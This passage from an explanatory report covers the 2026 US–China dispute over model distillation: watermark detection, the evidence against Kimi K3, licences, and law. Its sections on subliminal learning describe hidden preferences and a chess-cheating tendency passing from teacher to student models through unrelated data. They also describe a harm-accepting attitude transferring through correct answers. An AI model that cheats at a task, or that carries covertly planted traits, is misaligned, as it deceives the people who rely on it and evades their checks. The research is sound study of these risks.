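A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's output. In a common design, the software that picks each token uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half. The division changes from token to token, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 7. Chance would produce 130 or more in fewer than one in 50,000 such texts.

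A student trained on watermarked text can learn the same preferences, so its own output may also contain too many favoured tokens. Sander and colleagues described such text as "radioactive" in the title of a 2024 paper. Finding a watermark in a model's output would be strong evidence that it had trained on the teacher's outputs, though the developer might have taken them from the web. Not finding one would be much weaker evidence against such training. Rawat and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues as showing that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

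Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the United States was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models" (Reuters, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*). He named no company and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*.

If Bessent meant watermarks in the technical sense, the government could support the claim by naming the models and publishing the token counts. An American developer could let an independent laboratory count the tokens without making the key public. But Bessent may have been using the word loosely. K3, released five days earlier, sometimes called itself Claude, and a politician might well describe that as a watermark. It isn't a watermark in the technical sense, because nobody put it there as a marker and it can have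 other causes.

Rawat and colleagues found an accidental marker in the text of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The researchers replaced these characters in o1's text with plain codes and measured the resulting rise in a model's loss relative to a reference model's. The rise was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs, and at most 0.037 for models they did not expect to have learned from o1. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.94, although they had to compare R1 with a much older DeepSeek model, which may have inflated the figure. This is fairly close to what Bessent described, but it covers only one Chinese model, from January 2025. The researchers consider the test a cue rather than standalone evidence.

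### Testing a closed American model

| Test | What the tester needs | What it could show about a closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's weight fingerprint | the model's weights | whether it probably started from Chinese weights |
| VAIL's behavioural fingerprint | raw scores for every token | general resemblance to a Chinese family |
| Asking its name | ordinary access | a reason to look further |
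| Style and tool use | ordinary access | resemblance, but not who learned from whom |
| Rawat and colleagues' score | the model's probabilities, an earlier version and the teacher's reasoning | the likeliest teacher among the candidates |
| Watermark | text from the model, and the teacher's key | training on marked outputs |

Most of the more informative tests require the American company's help, because they need weights or probabilities that it does not release. Watermark tests are the exception because they need only the model's text, but they are of little use to Chinese developers. The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, so an American company running downloaded weights on its own machines can leave it out. A Chinese developer could watermark only the text that it serves from its own computers.

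Rawat and colleagues' method needs the suspected teacher's full reasoning traces and the suspected student's probabilities, and in each half of the dispute one of these is not public. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and measure its probabilities, but only Anthropic has the full reasoning traces of the suspected teacher. DeepSeek and Qwen models show their reasoning to everyone, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can measure the probabilities of their closed models. Anthropic could therefore run the test on K3 today and publish the result, but the commerce ministry could not run it on Claude or GPT. An independent auditor could, if the companies gave it confidential access to the models and their earlier versions.

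Without such access, outsiders may miss even distillation that a company has disclosed. ignacyr wrote in July that there seemed to be no evidence of distillation in Inkling, though Thinking Machines Lab says it fine-tuned the model partly on data from Kimi K2.5.

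## What a student model gains and inherits from its teacher

US security agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, and China's commerce ministry has replied by citing American use of Chinese models. Researchers have tested how much a student model gains from its teacher, mostly with small models. They have also tested whether the student picks up its teacher's preferences and attitude to risk as well as its skills.

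### Gains in measured ability

The best-known student models with a Chinese teacher are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
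|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME, while the smallest scored just over a third of R1's result. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's text are enough for these results. Nvidia used ten times as much R1 text on competition mathematics alone when it pre-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

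The table has no scores from before distillation. Epoch AI expressed the gain in terms of computing power. With distillation, a model needed several times less pre-training to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI found the difference between the two tests suspicious. After looking at broader evidence, it guessed that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow the roughly tenfold gap between Chinese and leading US companies but not close it.

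*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) compared three student models before and after training on a Chinese model's answers. Tang and Yen had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer 16,364 science and mathematics questions, then used only the correct answers to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral, and Granite-4.1-8B from the American company IBM. All three improved on questions they had not seen. When another model first rephrased the answers, the Qwen student gained 21 percentage points, Ministral about 10 and Granite only 3, which was too little to rule out chance. Granite probably had less to learn, since it still finished ahead of the Qwen student. Most scores on GPQA and on a test of following instructions barely moved, so the students mainly improved at the kind of question they were trained on.

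The training method can matter as much as the teacher. In its Qwen3 technical report, Alibaba says that a student trained on a fixed set of teacher answers scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. With on-policy distillation, in which the teacher rates the student's own answers, the score was 74.4%, and training used about a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning. An American developer could use on-policy distillation with a downloaded Chinese model as the teacher.

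The strongest model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, Alibaba's old QwQ-32B generated the leading open dataset of reasoning examples, and researchers have had little success replacing it with stronger models. Lambert suspects that the students' earlier training had adapted them too closely to Qwen. This helps explain why American developers keep using old or small Chinese teachers. Lambert lists Olmo 3, a model from the American Allen Institute for AI, as having used data from OpenThoughts, the project behind that dataset, so some of Olmo 3's reasoning examples probably came from an Alibaba model.

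### How much distillation explains Kimi K3

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written within days of the model's release, Lambert thinks distillation from closed American models explains K3's strength to "a relatively small degree" at most. Lambert gives more credit to Moonshot's own engineering, including design changes that Moonshot says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

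In Lambert's account, developers use distillation mainly early in post-training, when a teacher's answers give a model its first examples of how to reason or use tools. Lambert and Brand say models also pick up mannerisms at this stage, which is why some call themselves Claude. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and the more of it developers do, the less the teacher's answers contribute to the result.

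Beren (2026), who works at the US company Zyphra, makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples, though less efficiently. Beren also says that American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, through firms such as Scale and Mercor. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but querying a model is much cheaper. If Beren is right, distillation mostly saves Chinese companies money and effort. Beren says Zyphra also distils from models, but doesn't say whose.

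The technology analyst Ben Thompson draws the opposite conclusion, arguing in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the growth of reinforcement learning has made distillation more valuable. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the results, and they are expensive to build. Thompson says Chinese companies can use leading American models as teachers instead. He accepts that distillation doesn't explain all of their success.

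Lambert replies that a model like Fable is too slow and expensive to judge a whole training run. The cost alone may not rule it out. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $5 per million input tokens, reading 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, for a training run the size of Inkling's, would cost about $3 million, or $30 million if the attempts were ten times as long. A company training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model might be able to afford that. Hiding it would be harder, because grading each attempt separately would take nearly nine times the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

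Moonshot could have had Claude grade a much smaller sample and then trained its own judge on the grades. Lambert thinks DeepSeek may have used its 150,000 exchanges for something like this, or for a small experiment. So Thompson's mechanism is possible on a small scale, but there is no public evidence that it contributed much to K3.

Sequoia Capital makes a better argument, which does not depend on how companies run reinforcement learning. It argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stage of development, from a good model to one near the frontier. A teacher might therefore contribute little to a Chinese model's total ability and still account for much of its lead over American open models.

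Lambert's own estimates are consistent with this. In February, he calculated in Interconnects that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The calculation assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess. In the podcast with Brand, he said samples from an American model could gain a Chinese company a few months in a specific field. He puts K3 only three to five months behind the US frontier, so a few months would matter in that field.

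The timing of releases doesn't settle the question either. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that whatever K3 learned from Claude probably came largely from Fable, though he says distillation is far from a full explanation of K3's abilities. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that leading Chinese companies' scores on one index had risen faster than American companies' scores since sometime between August and October 2025. Distillation could have caused this, but scaling01 also suggests that catching up is easier than leading, and that the index covers skills that companies can readily train for.

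The strongest evidence for Lambert's view is that nobody has matched K3 or GLM-5.2 by distilling them. Anyone can query these models and read their reasoning, so Lambert and Brand argue that other developers would easily catch up if distillation were enough. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling on answers from the older Kimi K2.5, but Lambert still places Inkling below K3's class. The same reasoning implies a limit on how much American companies have gained from Chinese models. Nvidia used a large volume of Chinese models' outputs, but that does not mean Nemotron owes most of its ability to them.

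A developer could measure the effect of another company's answers by training the same base model with and without them, then putting both versions through the same reinforcement learning. Brand doubts that a Chinese company will publish such a comparison using Claude, because it would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning. Thinking Machines used Kimi openly, so it could publish one for Inkling.

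### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The student often began to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the word "owl".

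The effect was reliable only when both models came from the same base model. When the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model, the preference did not transfer. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change δ in its parameters, and the student is still the unchanged base model. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about *J*δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

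$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the step size. The second expression is never negative, so the step takes the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. Two models with different starting parameters have no such δ in common.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Many of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The addition's rank limits how many ways it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at middle ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions given to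 the student. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same default instructions as in training, and in 13% when it had none.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the learning rate for each rank and found instead that lower ranks always transferred more. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 87% of the time at the lowest rank and 3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference but needed far more data. Large developers have far more data, so they can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent the effect.

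Three studies tested models from different families. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) came closest to Nvidia's situation. It trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, had the teacher answer unrelated questions, and fine-tuned both another copy of Qwen3.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on the answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tried to pass animal preferences between Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group.

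| Study | Teacher and student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.6 | letter counting rose from 27.3% to 44.1% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6 to Nemotron | 9.5%, against 9.3% for the control |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen to OLMo | cat 1.7% (1.5% before), dog 13.2% (11.9%), tiger 6.2% (11.3%) |
| Tang, Anand and Paulo | Pythia to the same Pythia model | 97% of runs beat every control; median rise in those runs 35.3 points |
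| Tang, Anand and Paulo | between Pythia and OLMo | 14% of runs beat every control; median rise in those runs 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but it is rare and weak. Nemotron was able to learn to count letters, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%, but it did not learn to do so from Qwen's unrelated answers. Nvidia had already trained the Nemotron 3 family on a great deal of Qwen's text, but that did not make Nemotron similar enough to Qwen for the effect to appear.

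Models that American companies build on their own weights, such as Nvidia's Lightning and Thinking Machines' Inkling, are thus unlikely to pick up much from a Chinese teacher in this way. The risk is greater for models that start from Chinese weights, such as the Nemotron models that Nvidia built on Qwen, if the company then trains them on outputs from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues showed that more than harmless preferences can pass between such models. After training only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, a student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

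A company that builds on a Chinese model's weights also inherits any hidden behaviour already in them, whether or not it trains on the model's outputs. Sequoia Capital makes this point but says it is not alleging that Qwen, Kimi or any other Chinese model contains such behaviour.

### Attitudes carried by ordinary answers

Real distillation data consists of explanations, code and conversation, which can carry far more of a teacher's character than numbers can. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. The researchers removed answers that referred to the preference, with help from a model that had been told what to look for. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. Later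 work suggests that those answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and models could often find by reading them.

Tang and Yen tested a trait more closely related to safety. They made two altered copies of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both copies answered the science and mathematics questions, and the researchers again kept only correct answers. None of this text contained a harmful request or a refusal. The researchers then measured harm avoidance, the share of scenarios in which a model gave up some progress towards its goal to avoid a stated risk to people.

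IBM's Granite avoided harm in 28% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting copy, 45% after learning from the ordinary Qwen model and 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding copy. The two copies would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions in the text. Excluding those positions from training cut the gap between their students from 23 points to less than 10 but did not eliminate it. Having another model rephrase the answers did not reliably remove the gap either. Later safety training made Granite more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting copy remained 7 points less cautious than the student of ordinary Qwen.

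An American model can therefore inherit an attitude to risk from a Chinese teacher's correct answers to science questions. But Tang and Yen built the harmful attitude into the teacher themselves. When Granite trained on rephrased answers from the ordinary Qwen model, its harm avoidance rose by 13 to 21 points, although the rephrasing may have caused some of that. The results also varied by teacher, and altered copies of a Mistral model hardly changed Granite's behaviour. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, so the study does not support the idea that Chinese teachers weaken American models' refusals.

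### Nvidia's filter for political content

In the Lightning model card, Nvidia reports that its distillation data occasionally included reasoning and answers in which some teacher models implicitly sided with particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". The company searched for keywords and text patterns typical of such material and deleted every example that matched.

Nvidia did not name the teachers or the countries concerned, or say how many examples it deleted. Chinese models are the most likely source, because they helped generate about five sixths of the fine-tuning examples for which Nvidia names a model. But the description could also fit an American or European model.

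Keyword filters work best on explicit statements, such as slogans or the names of leaders. Nvidia was also worried about answers that take a side implicitly, which need not contain any particular word. In the United Kingdom experiment, a preference survived a stricter filter than Nvidia's, so some political slant may well have remained in Nvidia's data. The experiments on Nemotron, OLMo and Granite do not show how much of it would reach the finished model, because they tested letter counting, favourite animals and risk-taking rather than opinions about Taiwan or the Chinese Communist Party. Nvidia has released the filtered data, so outside researchers could look for what the filters missed and train a small model on the data to see whether any slant carries over.

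## Licences, terms of service and the charge of a double standard

Whether Washington is applying a double standard depends less on how much American companies learned from Chinese models than on whether they had permission. The ministry made the accusation in both of its statements and gave its reasoning most fully in September. In Sinocism's translation, the argument comes to this:

1. Model developers all over the world, including American ones, use distillation.
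2. American companies have distilled Chinese models extensively.
3. Washington accuses only Chinese companies of distillation attacks, and threatens only them.
4. Washington therefore applies a double standard.

The ministry's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that what American companies did with Chinese models is relevantly similar to what Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing. The ministry gave a reason to doubt this in the same paragraph, where it said that Chinese open-source models are available to companies worldwide, including American ones, to help them develop their own models. By that account, American companies used the models as offered, whereas Washington accuses Chinese companies of getting around a ban.

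### What the Chinese licences allow

DeepSeek gives the clearest permission to train on its models' outputs. It released R1's weights on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell software as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The licence does not mention outputs, so training on them does not breach it. On the same day DeepSeek updated its API terms to give customers whatever rights it has in the outputs and to list "training other models (such as model distillation)" among the permitted uses (DeepSeek, 2025). Nvidia could therefore generate its competition mathematics with R1 either on its own machines or through DeepSeek's service. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on an open-source discussion forum, DeepSeek later released a version of V3 under the MIT licence too.

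An American developer could easily break a condition of Alibaba's older licence. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covers Qwen2.5-72B, allows developers to train on the model's outputs. But anyone who distributes the resulting model, or makes it available, must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. Selling access to a closed model through an API probably counts as making it available, so a company that trained such a model on Qwen2.5-72B's outputs would have to disclose this. Companies whose products have more than 100 million monthly users also need a separate licence to use Qwen2.5-72B commercially. Both conditions could matter to Meta if the anonymous reports about Avocado are right and Meta used this version of Qwen.

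Most of Nvidia's Qwen-generated text came from the later Qwen3 models. Alibaba released those under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose conditions apply to copies and modified versions of the software, but not to text the software produces. So Nvidia did not need to display Alibaba's notice for that text.

Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, which is listed under a "Modified MIT License" (European Open Source AI Index, *Kimi K2.5*). Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, adds one condition to the standard text. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work must display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence does not mention outputs. A student model trained on Kimi's answers contains none of Kimi's weights, so it probably isn't a derivative work,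 although Moonshot could argue otherwise.

Moonshot published K3's weights under stricter terms on 27 July, the day of the ministry's first statement. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes a clause that requires companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if they run a "Model as a Service" business and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. The blog Interconnected describes this as a limit on reselling K3 as a cloud service and calls the threshold "comically low". The clause as Willison quotes it is broader, so a large cloud company that ran K3 privately, solely to generate training data for a commercial model, might also need Moonshot's agreement.

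Z.AI published GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in 2025. The trade publication The Stack, in a passage quoted by Stratechery, calls the later GLM-5.2 "open-source". In its strict sense, the term means that the licence doesn't limit how people use the model, but journalists often apply it to any model with public weights.

| Model | Licence | Training on its outputs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
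| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | unrestricted; the API terms expressly allow it | keep the notice in copies of the model |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba's own | allowed | display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen"; separate licence above 100 million users |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | not mentioned | keep notices in copies of the model |
| Kimi K2 | modified MIT | not mentioned | display the model's name in very large products |
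| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | may need an agreement | separate agreement for larger hosting businesses |
| GLM-4.5 | MIT | not mentioned | keep the notice in copies of the model |

Nothing in these licences prohibits training a competing model. The newer restrictions seem aimed at companies that would sell access to a Chinese model in competition with its developer. Alibaba has taken the same course as Moonshot. It released the small Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but placed licensing limits on the large Max version, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Forkast reports a $50 million threshold for hosting businesses and interprets the clause as protecting Alibaba's own API sales.

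The licences for downloaded weights don't cover the developers' online services, where Moonshot and Alibaba can set stricter terms. The openness that the ministry described is real, but developers could close future models and regulators could restrict access. On 20 July, commenting on Stratechery's article of that day, Willison noted that Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they had announced no final policy.

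### What the American terms forbid

Anthropic's customers own the text that Claude writes for them, but Anthropic restricts what they may train on it. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows them to build tools that do not compete with Claude, such as sentiment classifiers, summarisers and semantic search. It forbids training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It also bans using outputs "as training targets for models", which is how a permitted classifier is normally trained, so the page is not quite consistent, though its ban on competitors is clear. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, has a similar ban and also forbids helping anyone else train a competing model.

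Anthropic justifies the rule partly on safety grounds. A model trained on Claude's answers lacks Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot monitor how people use it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason, since it does not want customers to use its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. The safety reason applies to any general-purpose model trained this way, but Anthropic can waive the ban.

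OpenAI has a comparable rule. ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content* reports that its terms do not clearly mention distillation but bar customers from using output to develop competing models. An expert interviewed in University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* calls distillation "totally normal" where the stronger model's licence permits it, and says that OpenAI's terms do not. Google evidently forbids it as well, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies in its title use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about distillation attempts that violate their terms.

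The bans on training competitors apply regardless of nationality. Neither an American start-up nor Moonshot may build a rival chatbot from Claude's answers. Sequoia emphasizes this because it means Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude.

Access, however, depends on a company's location and ownership. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes, and so are Anthropic's. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, but it also mentioned distillation.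 The terms bar a majority Chinese-owned company from using Claude at all, while an American company can use it for almost anything except building a rival.

### Kratsios's distinction

Sokhansanj quotes Michael Kratsios as calling distillation a "vital part" of creating open models when developers use it legitimately. In July, Kratsios condemned distillation that is large-scale, covert and aimed at theft, rather than the kind that makes smaller models. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) reports that he supported his accusation by writing that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, and that this let it switch quickly between methods of access and avoid detection.

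Kratsios combined several tests in one sentence, and some of them don't separate American from Chinese conduct. The size of the model being trained is a poor test, because Thinking Machines trained Inkling, which is not a small model, on Kimi's answers. The amount of output taken doesn't separate them either, since Nvidia took far more from DeepSeek's models than Anthropic accused DeepSeek of taking from Claude.

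Nvidia published its list of teacher models, so it is easier to distinguish from Moonshot on grounds of secrecy than American companies in general are. Thinking Machines left Kimi out of its formal documents, and if Meta distilled Qwen, it did not tell the public. But both companies were free to use those models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of a different kind of secrecy, hiding from the model's owner so that the owner could not stop it.

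The remaining issues are permission and deception. But the policy, as Axios understood it, puts breaking a contract in the same category as using a false identity. The charge of a double standard is much stronger if a breach of terms alone is enough for Washington to call something theft.

### The ministry's reply about unfair terms

In September the ministry accused certain American companies, which it did not name, of abusing their competitive position by imposing unfair conditions in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. The Chinese term for such conditions is 霸王条款, literally "overlord clauses", a common expression for one-sided conditions that a stronger party writes into a standard contract. The ministry suspected that Washington's accusations were meant to endorse these clauses.

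This reply deals with the main weakness in the ministry's argument. American companies have permission that Chinese companies lack, but only because Chinese developers gave it and American developers refused it. If the refusal is illegitimate, that difference matters less. The ministry also has a fair point about discrimination, because Anthropic's ownership rule excludes even Chinese-owned companies that have done nothing wrong.

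But the ministry objected to the geographic limits and did not mention the ban on building competitors, which it would have to challenge to defend distillation. Without the geographic limits, Moonshot could buy access to Claude on the same terms as an American start-up, but those terms would still forbid it to train Kimi on Claude's answers. An unfair term may be a good reason to challenge a contract or buy from another company, but it does not obviously justify opening thousands of accounts under false names.

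The ministry can reasonably say that its own side is more generous, and DeepSeek's terms support this. But giving away its weights does not entitle a developer to use a competitor's closed model. The ministry's argument is better understood as a case for different rules than as a finding that Washington applies the current ones unequally.

### What the law protects

In its February report, Anthropic accused the three laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities "illicitly". *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, interprets this as a claim that competitors may not legally distil Anthropic's models. The law is less favourable to Anthropic than that claim suggests.

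Copyright is the weakest basis for such a claim. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US court held that copyright requires a human author. Claude's answers normally have no human author, or at least Anthropic is not the author. Anthropic's terms for schools transfer its rights, "if any", in the outputs to customers who comply with the contract. A customer who breaks the contract might not receive those rights, but Anthropic would have little to sue over if the rights do not exist.

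Copyright also doesn't protect a way of working. Monash Lens compares distillation with reverse engineering, which courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix* because the companies were studying how a product worked. The cost of building a model doesn't change this, since the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* that hard work alone creates no copyright. Patents offer developers little protection, because getting one requires publishing the method, and Sokhansanj adds that distillation does not in itself copy a patented method.

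Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights easily qualify, but a model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj thinks the best counter-argument is that networks of false accounts let a distiller learn more than a normal customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against a competitor accused of scraping insurance quotes on a large scale. But that case also involved a proprietary database and copied software code, and Sokhansanj thinks the ruling does not extend to distillation.

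Sokhansanj says that the answer could change if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. DeepSeek allegedly asked for the reasoning behind finished answers. Those requests do not clearly meet his condition, because they produce a new explanation that may differ from the hidden reasoning.

American companies therefore rely mainly on contract law, as *Distilling the arguments down*, a post on a newsletter about AI and copyright, notes. A company that accepts Anthropic's terms and then trains a competitor on Claude's answers has breached them, but winning a lawsuit over it is harder. Monash Lens points out that a contract binds only its parties, and a distiller working through resellers may never have accepted the terms itself. Anthropic would also have to prove who was behind each account and what harm they caused.

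Damages could be small as well. The contract for schools bars both sides from recovering lost profits and caps liability at the greater of the previous year's fees or $100. Anthropic's agreements with businesses may set other limits, but under a clause like this, a distiller would owe no more than it had paid for a year's access. Anthropic could still ask a court to order the distiller to stop.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, doubt that such terms are enforceable. They argue that copyright probably protects neither weights nor outputs, so there may be nothing to license, and that federal copyright law may override contract claims that try to create a similar right. They think bans on building competing models are especially vulnerable. Their argument applies to companies in both countries. If weights have no copyright, Alibaba could find it just as hard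 to enforce its "Built with Qwen" rule against an American company that downloaded the model, at least in an American court, though Alibaba's licence sends disputes to the courts in Hangzhou under Chinese law.

Deception is more serious than breaking a website's terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act; the person must have entered a part of the system that was closed to them. Sokhansanj argues that a company could still be liable if it returns under false identities after the provider has cut it off. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to obtain protected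 records. Anthropic's allegations about fraudulent accounts, if true, fall into this area.

Chinese law has a similar rule. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business to use fraud, coercion or the circumvention of technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms that business and disrupts competition. Answers written on request may not count as data that a developer "holds", and Anthropic might not be able to win such a case in a Chinese court. But opening false accounts to evade a block is close to the conduct the law describes. The ministry's claim that the American accusations had no legal basis is therefore overstated under either country's law.

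The ministry is right that training on another model's answers is not theft in any established legal sense, but Washington is also right that the methods it attributes to Chinese companies may be unlawful. Nobody has accused Nvidia or Thinking Machines of using such methods on Chinese models.

### Training on other people's work

A common objection to the American companies is that they trained their own models on text without the authors' consent. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that because they built their models by crawling other people's servers, they are poorly placed to complain when others query theirs at scale. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post from the intellectual property blog IPKat, finds Anthropic's complaint strikingly similar to those of the authors and artists whose work was used to train AI models.

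Music publishers are now making that complaint in court. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late August, a month after the ministry's first statement. The publishers describe Anthropic in much the same language that US officials use about Moonshot.

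AI developers answer that training on published text is fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A federal judge in California accepted this defence from Meta. Thirteen authors then asked to appeal, saying that other judges had ruled differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal research tool on content from its competitor Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but that lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning soon in cases that do.

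The ROSS case is the closest of these to distillation, because a company used a competitor's product to train a rival product. It still gives Anthropic little help against Moonshot, since people wrote Westlaw's summaries, while Claude's answers are machine-generated. It may even hurt Anthropic, because the more weight courts give to the harm of training a substitute on someone's work, the stronger the case for songwriters and novelists who say that models compete with them.

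Developers could also argue that a Claude customer has agreed to a contract, while someone reading a public web page usually has not. That legal difference is real, but it doesn't remove the moral objection, because it gives companies that can impose terms on their users more protection than writers whose work was already online.

The objection is a good one against the companies, but it gives little support to the ministry, which did not raise it in either statement. Chinese developers also train on text from the web, and the objection concerns the behaviour of American companies, whereas the ministry accused the American government of inconsistency. The government would be open to a similar objection only if it defended free use of authors' work for training while treating model outputs as property. Sokhansanj warns against something close to this, arguing that new rights over outputs would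 let the leading laboratories learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them.

### Proposals to open up American models

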